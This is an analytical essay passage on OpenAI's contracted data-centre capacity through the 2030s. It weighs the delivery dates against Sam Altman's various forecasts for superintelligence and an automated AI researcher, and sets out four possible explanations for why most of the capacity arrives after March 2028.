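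The table applies the seven-month lead time to the central estimate. It covers 26 GW of contracted capacity, nearly all of it projected rather than running. It assumes that the campuses grow fairly steadily between the dates in that estimate, and that the last 3.7 GW at PORTS-Pike starts in 2033 or 2034.

| Reading of "a few thousand" | End date | Starts early enough to help with training | Starts in the last seven months | Starts later |
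|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 days | March 2030 | 15 GW | 3 GW | 8 GW |
| 3,000 days | December 2032 | 22 GW | 1 GW | 4 GW |
| 4,000 days | September 2035 | 26 GW | None | None |
| 5,000 days | June 2038 | 26 GW | None | None |

The second row adds up to 27 GW because of rounding. The 15 GW in the first row is especially uncertain, and would be roughly 8 GW in the low case and 20 GW in the high case.

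If Altman meant 2,000 days, superintelligence would arrive in the middle of the 2029 to 2032 building programme, and about 8 GW would start too late to help create it. If he meant 3,000, it would arrive three weeks before the end of 2032, when OpenAI expects to finish PORTS-Pike, and nearly all the contracted capacity would start in time.

If superintelligence takes 4,000 or 5,000 days, it would arrive after every delivery in OpenAI's current contracts. OpenAI would have replaced most of those chips by then, if they last the five years Altman has assumed for data-centre equipment. The compute that mattered most would probably be capacity OpenAI hasn't contracted for yet.

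A seven-month lead time may also be too short for a system so far beyond GPT-5.5. If the lead time were longer, less of the capacity would start early enough to help train it, but only the 2,000-day row would change much.

### Altman's other dates

Altman has written and spoken about the timing of superintelligence several times since 2024, often in ways that suggest an earlier date. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" but gave no year. He did give years for smaller steps, writing that systems that can figure out new insights would "likely" arrive in 2026 and that robots that can do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027. He also wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

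The 2026 prediction looks about right. OpenAI published results that year for nearly 400 long-standing mathematical problems, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, although some mathematicians accused the company of something close to plagiarism over an earlier result. The essay also describes the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes extremely fast, as happening "bit by bit". If Altman thinks of superintelligence in the same way, there may be no single date to compare with the data centres' delivery dates.

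He was more specific in February 2026, when he said at the India AI Impact Summit that OpenAI believed it might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He added that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* (Sharma, 2026) includes his caveat to this second prediction: "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration."

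Two years from that speech is February 2028, at least two years before the earliest date that "a few thousand days" could plausibly mean. If the system were finished by then, the comparison with compute would be almost the same as for the automated researcher. About 19 GW would arrive too late to help build the system and could only be used to run or improve it.

February 2028 is also a month before OpenAI's deadline for the automated researcher. It would be strange to build superintelligence before an AI that does research under supervision, so either Altman was using "a couple of years" loosely, or his "early versions" of superintelligence are close to what OpenAI calls the automated researcher.

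His prediction about intellectual capacity depends on compute differently, because it concerns how much AI is running rather than how clever any one system is. Machines that start running in December 2028 would still count toward it. The prediction covers the whole industry, but OpenAI's own contribution would be about half as large if its deliveries came a year late.

ABC News reported on July 27 that Altman claimed the singularity had arrived (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), he also said that he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about "the next thing" after superintelligence. He
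 gave no date for superintelligence in either remark, but he would be unlikely to talk this way if he expected to wait until 2038 for it.

On 1 December, at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business, Altman said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He also expected that people's ideas of what AI can do would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. Taken literally, the first claim would meet some definitions of superintelligence. But OpenAI's older definition was AI "vastly smarter than humans", and Altman was on stage with the head of a company that sells OpenAI's models, so the claim is better read as enthusiasm than as a forecast.

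The day before, in a post published with Brockman, he had called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, which could loosen as safety improves. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Altman also wrote that alignment and "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, would limit progress in the immediate term. He didn't mention compute. If he is right, a few extra gigawatts in 2027 or 2028 might not bring superintelligence any closer.

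### Four explanations for the late capacity

OpenAI could have contracted for so much capacity due after March 2028 to run automated researchers once they exist, or to serve customers. It might want the machines sooner but be unable to get them. Or it could be protecting itself in case progress is slower than it hopes.

OpenAI's stated reason for the PORTS-Pike lease fits more than one of these. It said it was contracting for the capacity based on "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for our products". It didn't mention automated researchers, though they could do part of the work of frontier training. Altman has tied the programme more directly to research. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, the interviewer asked what united OpenAI's announcements and infrastructure deals, and Altman began by saying the company was trying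 to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

In the central estimate, capacity grows by about 0.3 GW a month in the seven months to the end of March 2028 and about 0.5 GW a month in the rest of that year, so it would grow faster just after the automated researcher is supposed to exist. That timing seems to support the idea that the machines are for automated researchers. But more than half of the later growth comes from the Oracle campuses, and OpenAI signed that agreement three months before it announced the researcher's date. OpenAI may already have had the date in mind, but the campuses would be opening around then anyway.

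Automated researchers also probably wouldn't need all of the late capacity. In AI 2027's forecast, a fictional AI lab uses 40 to 45% of its compute to run AI researchers and their experiments. The same share of OpenAI's 19 GW would be about 8 GW. Automated researchers could use even less if people have to check their work, because OpenAI may run short of supervisors before it runs short of compute. Altman said in November that fully autonomous AI development without human oversight isn't currently safe, according to Mint's *'Heroes Have Flaws'*.

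**Customer demand** is the reason OpenAI gives most often. In April 2026 it wrote that it was looking for more sites because "demand for AI is growing". The cost of the capacity due after March 2028 makes this believable, even though a company raising money has an incentive to say it. At the Oracle contract's price, the 19.4 GW in the central estimate for the end of 2030 would cost about $260 billion a year, roughly two and a half times the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027. Investors could cover part of the difference for a while, but OpenAI can't keep that much capacity for long unless customers pay for most of it.

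Demand and research are hard to separate, however, because capacity used for training can also increase later demand. In the same April post, OpenAI described a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more compute.

**The speed of supply** best explains the dates themselves. Most of PORTS-Pike still needs new power plants and transmission lines, so OpenAI couldn't have had all 8 GW in 2028. Parts are scarce too. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI*, reports that the optical component maker Coherent has sold nearly all its output for 2027 and is taking orders for 2028. Micron, which makes memory chips, has commitments for more than three-quarters of its shipments in fiscal 2027 and can't see when supply will catch up with demand. So a customer that wants a lot of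 hardware in 2028 has to reserve it well in advance.

OpenAI has also been trying to get compute sooner. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI intended to buy AI chips from Google to help add processing power quickly, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. This suggests that OpenAI did not deliberately schedule most of its capacity for after 2028.

Altman's November warning about chipmakers counting on the same customers complicates this explanation. At a Semafor event on the 16th, he said OpenAI had only "some limited amount of demand and data centers". According to a longer version of his remarks in 格隆汇's Chinese-language report *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), when the industry had essentially one chip supplier, that supplier could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need and plan its production accordingly. Now several suppliers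 do the same and may all count the same future order. Altman said OpenAI neither could nor needed to buy all the chips these suppliers produce.

He said in the same remarks that the fundamentals of demand and data-centre construction were sound, so his concern doesn't mean that OpenAI expects to need less compute. Duprey thinks the concern is about timing, since supply and demand may not match over shorter periods. OpenAI also buys chips, so it benefits if chipmakers worry about finding customers. But if he is right, chips could be plentiful by 2028 while buildings and power are still scarce. The supply explanation would then depend on how fast developers can build sites, and the chip deals would be poor evidence of how much compute OpenAI wants.

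There is less evidence that the later capacity is **a hedge against slower progress**. If better algorithms are slow to arrive, OpenAI could try to compensate with larger training runs, which would need capacity reserved years before. That would be a reasonable motive, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have given it as a reason for any contract. In April it said it wanted to preserve "flexibility" and "optionality" as technology and demand change, and at PORTS-Pike it pays only for completed capacity. Those terms mainly protect OpenAI from having too much compute, not from the shortage that such a hedge would guard against.

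OpenAI's budget supports the same conclusion. Its latest projection puts spending on compute through 2030 at about $750 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Indian Express. If that spending starts in 2026 and prices stay at the level of the Oracle contract, the central estimate would cost about $660 billion over the period, and the high case, which reaches 30 GW, would cost about $950 billion. OpenAI therefore seems to be budgeting for somewhat more than the central estimate but much less than the high case. If it were mainly worried about slow progress, it would probably budget for more.

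### Why the order of dates can't settle it

All four explanations predict that most of the capacity will start after March 2028. Suppose the chance of seeing so much late capacity is 95% if OpenAI is building for automated researchers and 90% if it is building for customers. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise the first only from 50% to about 51%, because both explanations predict the late capacity almost equally well.

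Contracts for capacity due after March 2028 also don't show when OpenAI expects superintelligence. OpenAI could expect it in 2028 and still sign a 20-year lease, because superintelligence would need machines to run on, and the company would have good reason to want more of them afterwards. OpenAI might instead need the late capacity to build superintelligence, and so expect it after 2030, but a company that only expected many more customers would sign the same contracts. The PORTS-Pike lease will still be running in 2038, so it is compatible with every date in the table.

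If these were the only facts available, my best guess would be that the speed of supply explains most of the capacity's timing and expected demand explains most of its size. OpenAI's later behaviour should be more informative than its delivery dates.

| Explanation | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Running automated researchers | Research takes most of the new capacity once the researcher exists, even while customers face usage limits | The researcher exists, but research's share of compute stays flat or falls |
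| Customers' demand | OpenAI postpones buildings when revenue falls short, although research is on schedule | OpenAI keeps adding buildings after revenue stops growing |
| Speed of supply | OpenAI pays extra for early delivery and fills each building as soon as it opens | Finished buildings stand empty because OpenAI isn't ready to use them |
| Hedge against slower progress | OpenAI orders more compute after its models improve less than it expected | OpenAI cuts its orders when progress slows |

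Outsiders may be able to check some of these fairly soon. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI still plans to go public eventually, and a prospectus as detailed as Anthropic's would show roughly how OpenAI divides its spending between research and customers. OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text and which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If those figures level off, OpenAI's next few contracts will be the best test of the hedge.
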